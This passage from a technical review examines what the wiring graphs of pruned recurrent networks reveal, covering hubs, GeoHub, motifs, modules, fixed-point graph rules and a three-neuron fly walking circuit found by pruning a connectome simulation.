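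The hubs were mostly readout units, the first few units in each network, whose activities are the network's output. There were three for the Lorenz system and five for the heartbeat recordings. The remaining units, called hidden units, affect the output only through their connections. The readout units received far more connections than the hidden units did, while outgoing connections were spread more evenly. Hemmer and colleagues found the same pattern in networks of 100 units.

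The pruning method may have contributed to this, because the geometric score compares only the readout units' activity with the data. A connection into a readout unit changes that activity at the next step, whereas a connection between two hidden units can affect it only through other connections. Pruning with a different score would test whether the hubs still appear. Hemmer and colleagues call the degree distribution scale-free, but 50 units give too narrow a range of degrees to test for a power law, so "a few hubs" is the safer description.

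### Does the wiring matter more than the starting weights?

Hemmer and colleagues reset and retrained their networks after each round of pruning, so a good result could have come from the mask, the particular initial weights, or the combination of the two. To separate these possibilities, they kept each mask, drew new initial weights from the same distribution, and retrained. The new weights made little difference to the shape of the attractor or the frequencies in the generated series.

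Hemmer and colleagues conclude that topology matters most in their networks, whereas Frankle and Carbin had found the opposite in image classifiers. Hemmer and colleagues' result is less surprising given that they drew the initial recurrent weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Every network therefore started with connections close to zero, and one draw had little advantage over another.

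The test is also not evidence against the importance of the *trained* weights, because both versions of each network were fully trained and could reach suitable values. The test shows that many sets of initial weights lead to a good network if the wiring is right.

### GeoHub

If the wiring is what matters, it should be possible to skip the pruning and build a suitable graph from scratch. Hemmer and colleagues wrote an algorithm, GeoHub, that does this for n units, N of them readout units, with an average in-degree of k:

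1. Connect the N readout units to one another and add the remaining units without connections.
2. Let each unit send k/2 arrows. Choose each target with a probability proportional to its current in-degree, plus a bonus of k/2 if it is a readout unit.
3. Let each unit receive k/2 arrows. Choose each source with a probability proportional to its in-degree plus its out-degree plus k/4.

A small constant added to every degree gives units without connections a chance of being chosen. If k = 4 and a hidden unit and a readout unit each have an in-degree of 2, their weights in step 2 are 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so the readout unit is twice as likely to get the next incoming connection. Its lead then grows, as in a Barabási–Albert graph. Step 3 instead adds an extra k/4 to every unit's weight, which makes the choice more even and keeps strong hubs from forming among the senders.

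Hemmer and colleagues trained networks with GeoHub masks and with the three standard graphs on the Lorenz system, the bursting neuron and the heartbeat recordings. GeoHub did best on all three, closely followed by Barabási–Albert. At high sparsity, GeoHub networks performed about as well as fully connected ones. On the Lorenz system, with about 300 parameters per network, they needed fewer passes through the training data than the others to imitate the system reasonably well.

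The Watts–Strogatz graphs did worse than purely random ones, so high clustering without hubs seems to have hurt. This weakens the case for the small-world half of the description. Hemmer and colleagues still think small-world features explain GeoHub's lead over Barabási–Albert, but the two differ in other ways. All three standard graphs are undirected, so every link runs both ways, while GeoHub's links have directions. GeoHub also has a rule that favours the readout units. Either difference could account for a small lead.

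These experiments are good evidence that the wiring pattern makes a useful starting structure for training, but they don't explain how any trained network computes. The published graph statistics are averages over networks that imitate quite different systems, including a chaotic weather model (the Lorenz system) and a beating heart. If all of these networks have hubs at their readout units, the hubs can't explain why one produces a heartbeat and another the Lorenz attractor.

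### Do other networks show the same pattern?

Later results are mixed, and none comes from a replication of the original experiment. In the reservoir networks that Yadav and Stender pruned unit by unit, the distribution of degrees narrowed, so no hubs emerged. This is weak evidence against the original finding, because removing whole units from a random graph with fixed weights offers little opportunity to create hubs. Clustering depended on the task. In networks that started with 50 units, it rose by 50% on one of the waveform tasks and fell by 23% on the 10-step memory task. One finding agrees with Hemmer and colleagues. Pruning preferentially kept units that feed the output, raising their share above its initial half on every task, whereas the share receiving input did not change.

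*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) gives partial support for the idea that pruned networks are small-world. It describes networks whose units have positions in space. Pruning the connections with the longest delays made these networks small-world, raising clustering while leaving the path length close to that of a null model. Networks kept sparse by a penalty during training were not small-world. The small-world structure may reflect the pruning rule more than the computation, since removing the longest connections tends to leave groups of close neighbours whatever the task.

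Park and colleagues' ranking of graph types conflicts with GeoHub's results. They built a 1,024-node reservoir from a laser, a light modulator and a camera, with a computer supplying the connections, and varied only the graph. The small-world graph had the largest memory capacity and gave the best predictions of a chaotic series, ahead of the random and scale-free graphs. The two set-ups differ a great deal, though. Park and colleagues kept the recurrent weights fixed and predicted one step ahead from the true input, while Hemmer and colleagues trained every weight and let the networks run by themselves.

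*Prediction performance of random reservoirs with different topology for nonlinear dynamical systems* (Rathor, Jaurigue and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationship between a reservoir's topology and its performance as unresolved. In the paper's tests, making the connections symmetric improved predictions for two models of heat convection but made almost no difference for a model of turbulent flow. The best wiring probably depends on the system, the training and the performance measure, and there is no good reason yet to expect hubs in every pruned recurrent network.

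The choice of null model can also create a false advantage. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared a recurrent network wired like the fly's visual system, with 45,669 nodes and about 1.5 million directed connections, to a random graph of equal density. After five training steps, the fly network's error was 0.514 and the random network's was 0.698, but both had started from weights trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from scratch, the difference in error disappeared.

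The fly network still had slightly lower activity until Dhiman switched to a stricter null model, which preserves every node's in-degree and out-degree by repeatedly replacing two arrows, a→b and c→d, with a→d and c→b. Compared with this graph, the fly's wiring had no advantage in error or activity. The test was limited because it covered at most ten training steps and the swaps left at least two thirds of the arrows in place. The method would suit GeoHub well, because swapping arrows until the triangles are gone would keep the graph's hubs and directions. Retraining would then show whether the clustering contributes anything.

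### Can wiring reveal the task?

If topology reflects what a network computes, networks trained on different tasks should have different wiring. Klinger, Motta and colleagues tested this in *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* (2021), a study of what maps of brain wiring can reveal. They trained eight recurrent networks, each with 1,800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory units. Four learned to tell seven natural textures apart using a row of 100 pixels, and the other four learned to produce one of two stored sequences on command.

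All eight networks began with every possible connection between different units. Whenever performance stopped improving, Klinger and colleagues removed the weakest 10% of the remaining connections and continued training. Performance began to fall only after more than 99.6% of the connections were gone, which left about 16,000 of the original four million.

They described each network with six statistics:

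- Four measure reciprocity, or how often a connection from one unit to another is matched by one in return, relative to a random graph. There is one for each combination of excitatory and inhibitory units.
- One counts closed routes of five steps among the excitatory units, again relative to a random graph.
- One is the correlation between the excitatory units' in-degrees and out-degrees.

With 24% of the connections left, a density typical of the mouse cortex, a random graph would have about 24% of its connections reciprocated. For the excitatory units, the proportion was 1.48 times as high in the texture networks and 1.46 times as high in the sequence networks. None of the six statistics differed significantly between the tasks. The overall separability index, d′, was 0.495, which corresponds to a 64% chance that two networks trained on the same task have more similar statistics than two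 trained on different tasks; 50% would mean the statistics carried no information about the task.

The networks became easier to tell apart when Klinger and colleagues pruned them to well below 11% of their connections. The index rose to 1.45, which corresponds to a chance of about 85%. They got a similar result at 24% density by ignoring the weaker half of each network's connections. With those connections ignored, excitatory reciprocity was 3.6 times the random level in the texture networks and 7.8 times in the sequence networks. They could also tell from the six statistics whether two networks shared a task with 85% accuracy, compared with 57% for always answering "different tasks".

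A likely explanation is that a network with 24% of its connections still has at least 60 times as many as it needs, and the unneeded ones hide the pattern. This is encouraging for pruning, since we can learn more about the task from the wiring once most of it is gone. But the result comes from only eight networks and two tasks, and the 50% cut-off was one of 19 that the researchers tried. The statistics also sort the networks into groups without explaining how the networks work. For example, the sequence networks have more two-way connections, but that doesn't show how they store a sequence.

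### Expansion

Path lengths can stay short even if only one link connects two halves of a graph. Expansion measures how free a graph is of such bottlenecks. For each group of at most half the nodes, we divide the number of outside nodes linked to the group by the group's size. The graph's expansion is the smallest of these ratios. In the four-unit example, ignoring the arrows' directions, each unit has at least two neighbours and each pair of units has two neighbours outside the pair, so the expansion is 2/2 = 1. For two groups of ten units joined by one link, the expansion is at most 1/10.

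Checking every group soon becomes impossible, so researchers use the eigenvalues of the table of connections instead. A large gap between the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the second largest, λ₂, guarantees good expansion. Kalra, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Expansion in Pruned Recurrent Neural Network Layers Preserve Performance*, use this criterion:

λ₂ < 2√(d − 1)

Here d is either the average number of links per node or λ₁. With an average of ten links, for example, λ₂ has to be below 6. The recurrent weights are treated as a graph with two columns of nodes, one for the units at the current step and one for the same units at the next step.

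In tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands, Kalra and colleagues repeatedly pruned the smallest-magnitude weights from recurrent networks and LSTMs with 128 hidden units. They report that accuracy stayed close to its original level as long as the criterion held and began to drop when it failed. The drop was sharper when they added noise to the images. They suggest using the criterion to decide when to stop pruning.

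Their own thresholds make that difficult. In the plain recurrent network trained on digits, when every connection counted equally, the recurrent connections failed one version of the criterion with 50% of them left and another with 35% left. When the calculation included weight sizes, they failed only with 2.9% left. Accuracy can't begin to fall at all three points. Expansion and accuracy both eventually decline as connections are removed, so their declining together is weak evidence that one causes the other. A better test would compare two networks with the same number of connections, only one of which meets the criterion.

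### What the statistics leave out

Degree, path length and clustering depend only on which arrows exist, so they can be the same for networks that behave differently. In the storage network, changing the weight from A to S from −2 to 2 changes none of these statistics. But when an off pulse arrives, A now excites S just before D inhibits it, and in the pruned version {S, A} the bit never switches off. Most graph statistics don't reflect the signs of weights, although Klinger and colleagues' reciprocity measures do so by treating excitatory and inhibitory units separately.

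The sizes of the weights matter just as much. If S's connection to itself falls from 1 to 0.4, S's total input without a pulse is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and S loses the bit after one step, even though the graph is unchanged. When Kalra and colleagues included the weights, their thresholds moved from 35% or more to 2.9%. Klinger and colleagues could separate the tasks at 24% density only by using the weights to decide which connections to ignore.

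The graphs also leave out timing. Path length counts arrows, which is a fair guide to delay only if units keep none of their own activity from one step to the next. In Hemmer and colleagues' main networks, each unit carries over part of its activity through a separate self-connection, which they did not prune and which their graphs omit. A unit that keeps 90% of its activity at each step takes about seven steps to fall to half, while one that keeps 50% takes a single step. A network could depend on that difference to produce a slow rhythm and a fast one, but the two units would look identical in the graph.

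## Loops, motifs and modules: linking the graph to the dynamics

We can learn little about what a network does from its degree, path length and clustering, but some features of a graph limit the network's behaviour whatever the weights are. The clearest example is a lack of loops, because a network without loops cannot hold information indefinitely.

### Loops show where memory can reside

A loop is a path of arrows that returns to the unit it started from. The shortest kind is a self-loop, a unit's connection to itself. Self-loops count even if the published graph omits them, as Hemmer and colleagues' graphs do. If a graph has no loops, we can order its units so that every arrow points forward. A signal then moves forward at least one place at each step, so in a network of n units it is gone after at most n steps. With a constant input, such a network always settles into the same state,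 wherever it starts. It therefore can't store a bit, and it can't produce a rhythm unless its input is rhythmic.

To locate the loops, we divide the graph into strongly connected components. Two units belong to the same component if each can reach the other by following arrows. Take seven units with the arrows 1→2, 2→3, 3→2, 3→4, 4→5, 5→6, 6→4 and 6→7. For each unit, we list the units it can reach and the units that can reach it, then keep those on both lists:

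| Unit | Can reach | Reachable from | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | None | None |
| 2 or 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 7 | None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | None |

The components are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7}. Units 1 and 7 have no self-loops, so they can only pass signals on, and any lasting memory must be in one of the two loops. The components form a chain with no arrows leading back, so nothing stored in {4, 5, 6} can affect {2, 3}. Removing 3→2 would break the loop between 2 and 3, while removing 3→4 would leave both loops intact but disconnect them from each other.

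In the storage network, the only loop is S's connection to itself, so S must hold the bit in both minimal versions. In the 16-unit network from AlgZoo, units 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated component with loops, so the graph shows that they could be a memory before we know that they store the largest number so far.

A loop makes memory possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the weights of 2→3 and 3→2 were 0.5 and 0.8, a signal would shrink to 40% of its size on each trip around the loop and soon disappear. The decomposition is not very informative until pruning has removed most of the connections. In a random graph with 50 units and 190 arrows, the size of Hemmer and colleagues' pruned graphs, about 95% of the units would belong to a single component. Even one tiny weight leading back can merge two components, so the result depends on which weights we treat as zero.

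### Graphs that determine a network's fixed points

For one family of model networks, the graph reveals much more than where memory could be. Curto and Morrison, in *Graph Rules for Recurrent Neural Network Dynamics*, describe combinatorial threshold-linear networks, in which neuron i's activity x_i follows

dx_i/dt = −x_i + [Σ_j W_ij x_j + θ]₊

The brackets with a plus sign stand for ReLU. The model makes strong assumptions:

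- No neuron has a connection to itself.
- Every other weight has one of two values, −1 + ε if the graph has an arrow from j to i and −1 − δ if it does not.
- All neurons receive the same constant input θ, which is positive.
- δ is positive, and ε lies between 0 and δ/(1 + δ).

With the standard values ε = 0.25, δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, a connection has weight −0.75 if the graph has an arrow there and −1.5 if not. Every neuron therefore inhibits every other, but less strongly along an arrow. Curto and Morrison think of the neurons as excitatory cells surrounded by strong shared inhibition, which an arrow partly offsets.

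A set of neurons supports a fixed point if there is a resting state in which those neurons are active and all the others are silent. Curto, Geneson and Morrison (2018), in *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks*, proved a rule for sets in which every neuron receives the same number of arrows, d, from within the set. Such a set supports a fixed point exactly when no neuron outside it receives more than d arrows from it. If the set has s neurons, each of them has the activity

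x = θ / (s + δ(s − d − 1) − εd)

We can try this on four neurons with the arrows 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 and 3→4. In the set {1, 2, 3}, each neuron receives one arrow from the others, so d = 1 and x = 1/(3 + 0.5 − 0.25) ≈ 0.31. Neuron 4 also receives one arrow, which the rule allows. Its total input is 1 − (0.75 + 1.5 + 1.5) × 0.31 ≈ −0.15, so it stays silent. If we add an arrow from 2 to 4, neuron 4's input rises to about 0.08, so it switches on and the fixed point disappears.

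Curto and colleagues also proved that these fixed points are unstable if the set has more than one neuron and d is less than half its size. The fixed point of the three-neuron loop is therefore unstable. The fixed point with only neuron 4 active is stable, because neuron 4 has no outgoing arrows and its activity of 1 gives each of the others an input of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which keeps them silent. A third fixed point, also unstable, has all four neurons active. Curto and Morrison simulated a network with these three fixed points. Depending on its initial state, either neuron 4 alone stayed active or neurons 1, 2 and 3 took turns being active in a repeating sequence.

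That example suggests a way to predict rhythms as well as resting states. A core motif is a subgraph that, taken by itself, has only one fixed point, with all its neurons active. Curto and Morrison predicted one attractor for each core motif whose fixed point survives in the full network. They tested this on all 9,608 directed graphs with five neurons and correctly predicted the full set of attractors for 9,586 of them. The evidence is empirical, and no theorem yet guarantees the result for larger networks.

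Which stable fixed points a network has can still depend on ε and δ. A clique is a set of neurons with arrows in both directions between every pair, and it is target-free if no outside neuron receives an arrow from every member. Target-free cliques always support stable fixed points, and Curto and colleagues conjectured that no other sets of neurons do. *A six-neuron counterexample to the target-free clique conjecture* (Geneson, 2026) gives a network in which all six neurons are active at a stable fixed point, although they do not form a clique. The counterexample requires δ = 1.16ε and a very small ε. Geneson also proved that the conjecture holds for networks of n ≥ 3 neurons if ε is at most δ/(δ + n − 2). For six neurons and δ = 0.5, this limit is about 0.11, well below the standard ε of 0.25.

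### Why the rules do not carry over to trained networks

The biggest obstacle is that a missing arrow means strong inhibition in Curto and Morrison's networks, whereas in a pruned network it means that one unit has no direct effect on another. Two of their neurons with no arrows between them inhibit each other with weight −1.5, so whichever is active keeps the other silent, and the pair can store a bit. Two unconnected units in a pruned network can't store anything unless they have self-loops. Anyone who applied the graph rules directly to a pruning mask would therefore predict memories that the network doesn't have.

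Trained networks also mix excitation with inhibition, have a different bias for each unit and receive changing inputs. Their weights can take any value, and this alone makes most of the rules fail, even if every connection is inhibitory. *Robust motifs of threshold-linear networks* (2019) lets the weights vary freely while the graph stays the same, with an arrow now standing for any inhibition weaker than −1. Only a single neuron or a pair with arrows in both directions is then guaranteed to support a fixed point, and only if it sends no arrows to the rest of the network, so the three-neuron loop is no longer guaranteed to support one.

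Geneson (2025), in *Stable non-minimal fixed points of threshold-linear networks*, gives a three-neuron example that shows that networks with the same graph can have different stable states, and so different memories. The graph has arrows in both directions between neurons 1 and 3, and an arrow from 3 to 2. With weights of −0.75 and −1.5, it would produce two stable states, one with neuron 2 active alone and one with neurons 1 and 3 active. Geneson's weights range from −0.33 to −1.5. With these weights, neuron 2 alone is still stable, but when only neurons 1 and 3 are active, neuron 2 receives a total input of about 0.05 and switches on, so the other stable state has all three neurons active.

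The rules can help with networks that resemble the original model. *Diverse mean-field dynamics of clustered, inhibition-stabilized Hawkes networks via combinatorial threshold-linear networks* (2025) uses them to predict the activity of clustered spiking networks, treating each cluster of neurons as one node. In *Architectural constraints on recurrent network dynamics*, Curto makes a more modest claim about wiring in general, that a wiring map limits what a network can do without fully determining it.

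For a trained ReLU network with a constant input, we can still find the fixed points from the actual weights. We choose a set of active units, solve the linear equations for their activities, and check that these are all positive and that every other unit's total input is zero or less. A network of 16 units has 65,536 possible sets, which a computer can check quickly. Each unit that pruning removes halves that number.

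### Orderedness, and what random pruning does to it

Few pruned networks are completely free of loops, so it is useful to measure how close they come. Song (2025), in *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Weight-Tied Recurrent Computation*, defines orderedness as the largest share of the total weight that can point forward when we put the units in the best possible order:

O = 1 − (smallest possible sum of backward weights) / (sum of all weights)

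The sums use absolute values. Inputs always come first and outputs last, so only the hidden units can be reordered. In a loop with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, for example, at least one connection must point backward. In the best order, only the weakest connection does, so O = 1 − 0.5/3.5 ≈ 0.86. Song counts self-loops as forward, so even a network with an orderedness of 1 may be able to store information.

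Song trained small recurrent networks, in which every unit could receive connections from every other, on two tasks. One was exclusive-or (XOR) and the other was to calculate the average of the sines of two numbers. The input stayed constant while the network ran for a few steps. Top-k pruning kept the half of the weights with the largest absolute values, while random pruning removed each weight with a probability of one half. Song also pruned untrained networks as a control. These are the average changes in orderedness over 10 random seeds:

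| Pruning | Untrained | XOR | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Top-k | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.086 |
| Random | 0.170 | 0.243 | 0.104 |

About a third of the 0.116 increase in orderedness on XOR also appears in networks that have learned nothing, so the increase doesn't by itself show that pruning reveals a hidden one-way flow of information. Random pruning without any training produces a larger increase, 0.170, which Song calls an artefact of the definition. The fewer arrows a graph has, the easier it is to find an order in which most of them point forward. A graph with only one arrow between two units always has an orderedness of 1.

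Top-k pruning probably affects untrained networks less than random pruning does because it removes less of the total weight. Song drew the initial weights from a normal distribution, in which the larger half of the weights accounts for about 80% of the total. Keeping only that half therefore removes about 20% of the total, compared with about 50% when a random half is removed.

The right comparison is therefore with untrained networks pruned the same way. On XOR, orderedness rose 0.077 more in trained networks than in untrained ones with top-k pruning and 0.073 more with random pruning, so choosing the largest weights made almost no difference. On the sine task, it rose 0.047 more in trained networks with top-k pruning, but less in trained networks than in untrained ones with random pruning. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.03 and 0.08, about as large as these differences. The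 results fit the idea that training adds some one-way structure, but they are too noisy to establish it.

Pruning can affect any graph measure that changes with the number of connections. Loops, for example, become rarer as pruning continues, so a low loop count may reflect the amount of pruning more than the task. Comparison with a random graph of equal density controls for the number of connections, and comparison with an untrained network pruned by the same rule also controls for the pruning method.

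### Motifs

A motif is a small pattern of connections that appears much more often in a network than in comparable random ones. Researchers measure the difference with a z-score:

z = (N − mean of random counts) / (standard deviation of random counts)

Here N is how many times the pattern appears in the real network. If a pattern appears 30 times in the real network, and 20 times on average in random networks with a standard deviation of 4, then z = 2.5.

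Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, looked for motifs in 350 feedforward networks trained to compute the forces and abdominal twist needed to move a simulated hawkmoth from one flight state to another. The networks had the same layers but different initial weights. Zahn and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained until 98% of the weights were gone, then compared each network with 1,000 random networks that had the same number of connections in each layer.

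The pruned networks had similar connection patterns despite their different starting weights. Chains, in which one unit connects to a second and the second to a third, were rarer than in the random networks. Patterns in which several connections converged on one unit or spread out from one were more common. The z-scores were typically above 10 or below −10.

These scores are less informative than they look, because the random networks did not preserve each unit's degree. A unit with k incoming arrows has k(k − 1)/2 converging pairs. Two units that receive five arrows each therefore have 20 pairs in total, but the total rises to 36 if one receives nine arrows and the other receives only one. The high scores could simply reflect that some units had many more connections than others.

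The units' in-degrees and out-degrees determine the numbers of converging pairs, diverging pairs and two-arrow chains. If Zahn and colleagues had used random networks with the same degrees, like those Dhiman made by swapping arrows, the random networks would have had exactly the same counts as the real ones. Some of their other patterns would still provide a meaningful test, such as the bi-fan, in which two units both connect to the same two others.

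The study also uses only one task, so it can't show whether the motifs reflect flight control or would appear in any network pruned this way. Zahn and colleagues leave the link between the patterns and the networks' function to future work.

Feedback adds many more patterns. If arrows run only from one layer to the next, three units can form a connected pattern in three ways: a chain, a converging pair or a diverging pair. If arrows can run in any direction, there are 13, including three-unit loops and pairs with arrows both ways. A pattern's effect can also depend on the rest of the network. In the four-neuron example above, adding one arrow out of the three-neuron loop eliminated the loop's fixed point, although nothing inside the loop had changed.

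### Modules

A module is a group of units with many connections inside it and few to the rest of the network. Modularity measures how well a proposed grouping fits that description. For a graph without directions, it is

Q = Σ (share of links inside the group − (share of link ends in the group)²)

The sum runs over all groups. The squared term is the share of links we would expect inside the group if we joined the link ends at random, so the formula includes a simple null model. For example, if two triangles are joined by one link, each triangle contains three of the seven links and half of the link ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. The score still needs to be compared with scores from random graphs, because a search through many possible groupings will usually find one with a positive score even in a random graph.

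In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested whether modules in a pruned network match the parts of its task. They used logical functions built from simpler ones, so they knew the correct hierarchy in advance. In one function, two of the outputs depended on one pair of inputs and the other two on a different pair. After ordinary training, networks with two or three hidden layers did not clearly separate the two halves, even though they made no mistakes.

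Their method has four steps:

1. Remove the hidden units whose activity has the least estimated effect on the error, retraining after each round, until the network can no longer match its original accuracy. Go back to the last network that could, and try smaller cuts.
2. Do the same for individual connections, removing the smallest weights first.
3. Within each layer, group units that can reach similar sets of units in later layers, using a version of modularity to choose the number of groups.
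4. Merge groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections run between them.

The order of the first two steps matters. Pruning connections alone separated independent inputs but failed to find a small, densely connected group of units whose results several later units needed. Patil and colleagues suggest that the early rounds removed some connections from every unit, leaving none with enough to compute those results. Removing units first solved the problem.

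In one test, the network received images of two handwritten digits side by side and had to classify both. The method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. On a harder task that combined the two digits through three logical functions, the method usually found the three output modules but rarely separated the units in the middle layers.

The hierarchy it found also depended on the network's depth. For a function with five levels, it found all the parts in deep enough networks, but in shallower ones the middle and output parts merged into one module. The modules therefore reflect the architecture as well as the task, much as Csordás and colleagues' LSTM contained two adders when one could have been enough.

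The third step would fail in most recurrent networks. It separates units by which later units they can reach, but all the units in a strongly connected component can reach the same units, including one another, so they would end up in one group. With 95% of the units in a single component, that group would contain almost the whole network.

One way around this is to draw a copy of the network for each time step, with arrows running only from one copy to the next. This removes the loops, but every copy has the same connections. A unit might also belong to one module at one step and a different module at the next. Patil and colleagues tested only feedforward networks, so it is unclear whether their method could recover the parts of a task that a network performs over time.

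## A three-neuron walking circuit found by pruning a model of the fly nerve cord

A recurrent network needs loops to turn a steady input into a rhythm. The rhythm of walking could come from loops inside the nervous system or depend on signals from the moving legs. Experiments on cats, crayfish and locusts showed long ago that rhythmic commands to the muscles continue after researchers cut the sensory nerves, so the nervous system can produce such rhythms by itself. Biologists call a circuit that does this a central pattern generator, but until recently nobody had identified one for walking in any animal.

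In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), Pugliese, Chou and colleagues proposed a circuit that generates the rhythm of walking in fruit flies. They simulated part of the fly's nerve cord as a recurrent network and pruned it until three neurons were left. The network's weights came from a wiring map of the fly, not from training. It is still useful to compare with trained networks, because each of its units stands for an identified cell and the researchers could check their results against experiments on living flies.

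### A network built from a wiring map

The ventral nerve cord is the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. From a map of a male fly's cord, Pugliese and colleagues took 4,604 neurons involved in controlling the front legs. These were 144 motor neurons, which drive the leg muscles, 3,142 neurons that connect to them, and 1,318 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain. The weight w_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a plus sign if j probably releases an excitatory transmitter and a minus sign if it probably releases an inhibitory one. The activity r_i of neuron i follows

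τ_i dr_i/dt = −r_i + f_i(I_i + b Σ_j w_ij r_j)

Here I_i is any input from outside the network, and b converts synapse counts into input strength. The function f_i stays at zero until the input reaches the neuron's threshold, then rises with a slope called the gain and levels off at a maximum rate. The time constant τ_i sets how quickly the neuron responds.

Wiring maps don't include thresholds, gains, maximum rates or time constants, so Pugliese and colleagues drew them at random from plausible ranges, with time constants averaging 20 milliseconds. They also made larger neurons harder to excite, an adjustment they describe as critical to their results. They ran their main simulations about a thousand times with new random values, so the results don't depend on one particular set. None of the model neurons could fire in rhythmic bursts on its own, as some real neurons can.

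Any simulation of this kind also assumes that the predicted transmitters are correct and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. *Connectomes*, an article on what wiring maps offer neuroscience, points out that mistakes in the predicted transmitters carry over into the simulated activity, and that strength may not be proportional to synapse number. Pugliese and colleagues checked how much errors in strength matter by adding random errors to the weights. The rhythm persisted with errors of up to 10%, roughly the uncertainty in the synapse counts. These errors never changed a weight's sign, as a wrong transmitter prediction could.

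To find out which descending neurons produce a rhythm, the researchers activated 933 excitatory ones one at a time with a constant input. They scored rhythm from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect repetition) by comparing each active motor neuron's activity with a delayed copy of itself and averaging over the motor neurons. Only 37 descending neurons scored above 0.5 on average. The left and right copies of a neuron called DNg100, which was already known to make headless flies walk, scored highest, both at about 0.98. This is encouraging because nobody had adjusted the model to favour DNg100 or trained it to walk.

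### The pruning screen

DNg100 contacts more than 1,400 cells in the nerve cord, far too many for anyone to find the source of the rhythm by following connections. Pugliese and colleagues therefore pruned the network with a form of greedy deletion:

1. Give DNg100 a constant input, simulate one second of activity and remove every neuron that stays silent.
2. Pick one of the remaining neurons at random, favouring the less active ones. Silence it and run the simulation again.
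3. If the rhythm score is still at least 0.5, leave the neuron out, along with any others that have fallen silent. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Stop when no remaining neuron can go.

The screen could not remove DNg100 or the leg motor neurons. It also left every remaining weight and cell property unchanged, so each result is a sufficient subnetwork in the strict sense, unlike the rescaled networks that noise-prune produces.

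Pugliese and colleagues ran 1,024 screens on the male map and another 1,024 on a map of a female fly's cord. In the table, E stands for an excitatory neuron and I for an inhibitory one:

| Map | Neurons left | Screens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | E1, E2, I1 | 636 | 62.1% |
| Male | E1, E2, E3 and two other inhibitory cells | 123 | 12.0% |
| Male | E1, E2, I2 | 102 | 10.0% |
| Male | Other results | 163 | 15.9% |
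| Female | E1, E2, E3, I2 | 721 | 70.4% |
| Female | E1, E2, E5, I2 | 89 | 8.7% |
| Female | Other results | 214 | 20.9% |

Every circuit that appeared at least ten times in either map includes E1 and E2. The inhibitory neuron varies much more, and in 102 screens of the male map I2 replaced I1.

Each screen used new cell properties and a new removal order, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from each. Running many orders with one set of properties would separate the two effects. The screen is also more likely to remove quiet neurons, so when several neurons could do the same job, it tends to keep the most active one. This may have made I1 more likely to be kept.

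The female map gives less independent support than it appears to in the table. It had no automatic transmitter predictions, so Pugliese and colleagues inferred each neuron's sign from its developmental lineage. That rule would have made E2 inhibitory, but they made E2 and three other cells excitatory because the cells' lineage was uncertain in the male map and that map's classifier gave each a probability above 81% of releasing an excitatory transmitter. The correction is reasonable, but it makes E2's role in both maps depend on the same prediction.

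### How three neurons produce a rhythm

These are the synapse counts in the most common circuit from the male map:

| To ↓ / from → | DNg100 | E1 | E2 | I1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 187 | 0 | 19 | −531 |
| E2 | 0 | 539 | 0 | −172 |
| I1 | 0 | 17 | 71 | 0 |

DNg100 excites E1, and E1 excites E2. After a short delay, E2 activates I1, which inhibits both E1 and E2. With E1 and E2 quiet, I1 loses its excitation and falls silent too. DNg100 is still active, so E1 starts up again and the cycle repeats. E1 and E2 connect to different motor neurons, and E2 lags behind E1, so different muscles receive signals at different points in the cycle.

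Pugliese and colleagues found that the circuit still oscillates with only three connections between its neurons: E1 to E2, E2 to I1, and I1 back to E1. We can work out by hand when a loop like this produces a rhythm. Suppose all three neurons have the same time constant τ and respond in proportion to their input. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the strengths of the three connections, and let x, y and z be small departures of E1, E2 and I1 from their resting activities. Then

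τ dx/dt = −x − g₃ z

τ dy/dt = −y + g₁ x

τ dz/dt = −z + g₂ y

If the departures change over time as e^(λt), following them once around the loop gives

(1 + τλ)³ = −G, where G = g₁ g₂ g₃

One solution for λ is a negative number, which describes a departure that only fades. The other two are

τλ = −1 + G^(1/3) (1/2 ± i√3/2)

The real part, −1 + G^(1/3)/2, determines whether an oscillation grows or fades. The oscillation grows only if this is positive, which requires G to be greater than 8. The imaginary part sets the frequency. At G = 8 it is √3, so the loop oscillates at √3/(2πτ) cycles per second, or about 14 for a time constant of 20 milliseconds.

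The connections have to multiply the signal by 8 because, at this frequency, each of the three neurons halves it. Each neuron also delays the signal by a sixth of a cycle, which adds up to half a cycle. Inhibition inverts the signal, which is equivalent to another half-cycle delay, so the signal returns to E1 in step with itself. If all three connections have a strength of 1.5, G is about 3.4 and any oscillation dies out. If they all have a strength of 2.5, G is about 15.6 and the oscillation grows until the neurons reach their limits. Only the product of the strengths matters, so strong connections elsewhere can compensate for the connection from E2 to I1, which has only 71 synapses.

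Two neurons could not generate this rhythm, because each delays a signal by less than a quarter of a cycle and the loop needs a delay of half a cycle. A circuit with a neuron that excites itself is an exception, but Pugliese and colleagues note that such connections are rare in the fly's nervous system. Three is therefore probably the smallest number of neurons that can generate a rhythm in this model. In the terms used earlier, the circuit of E1, E2 and I1 is a minimum as well as minimal, although the circuit with I2 is just as small.

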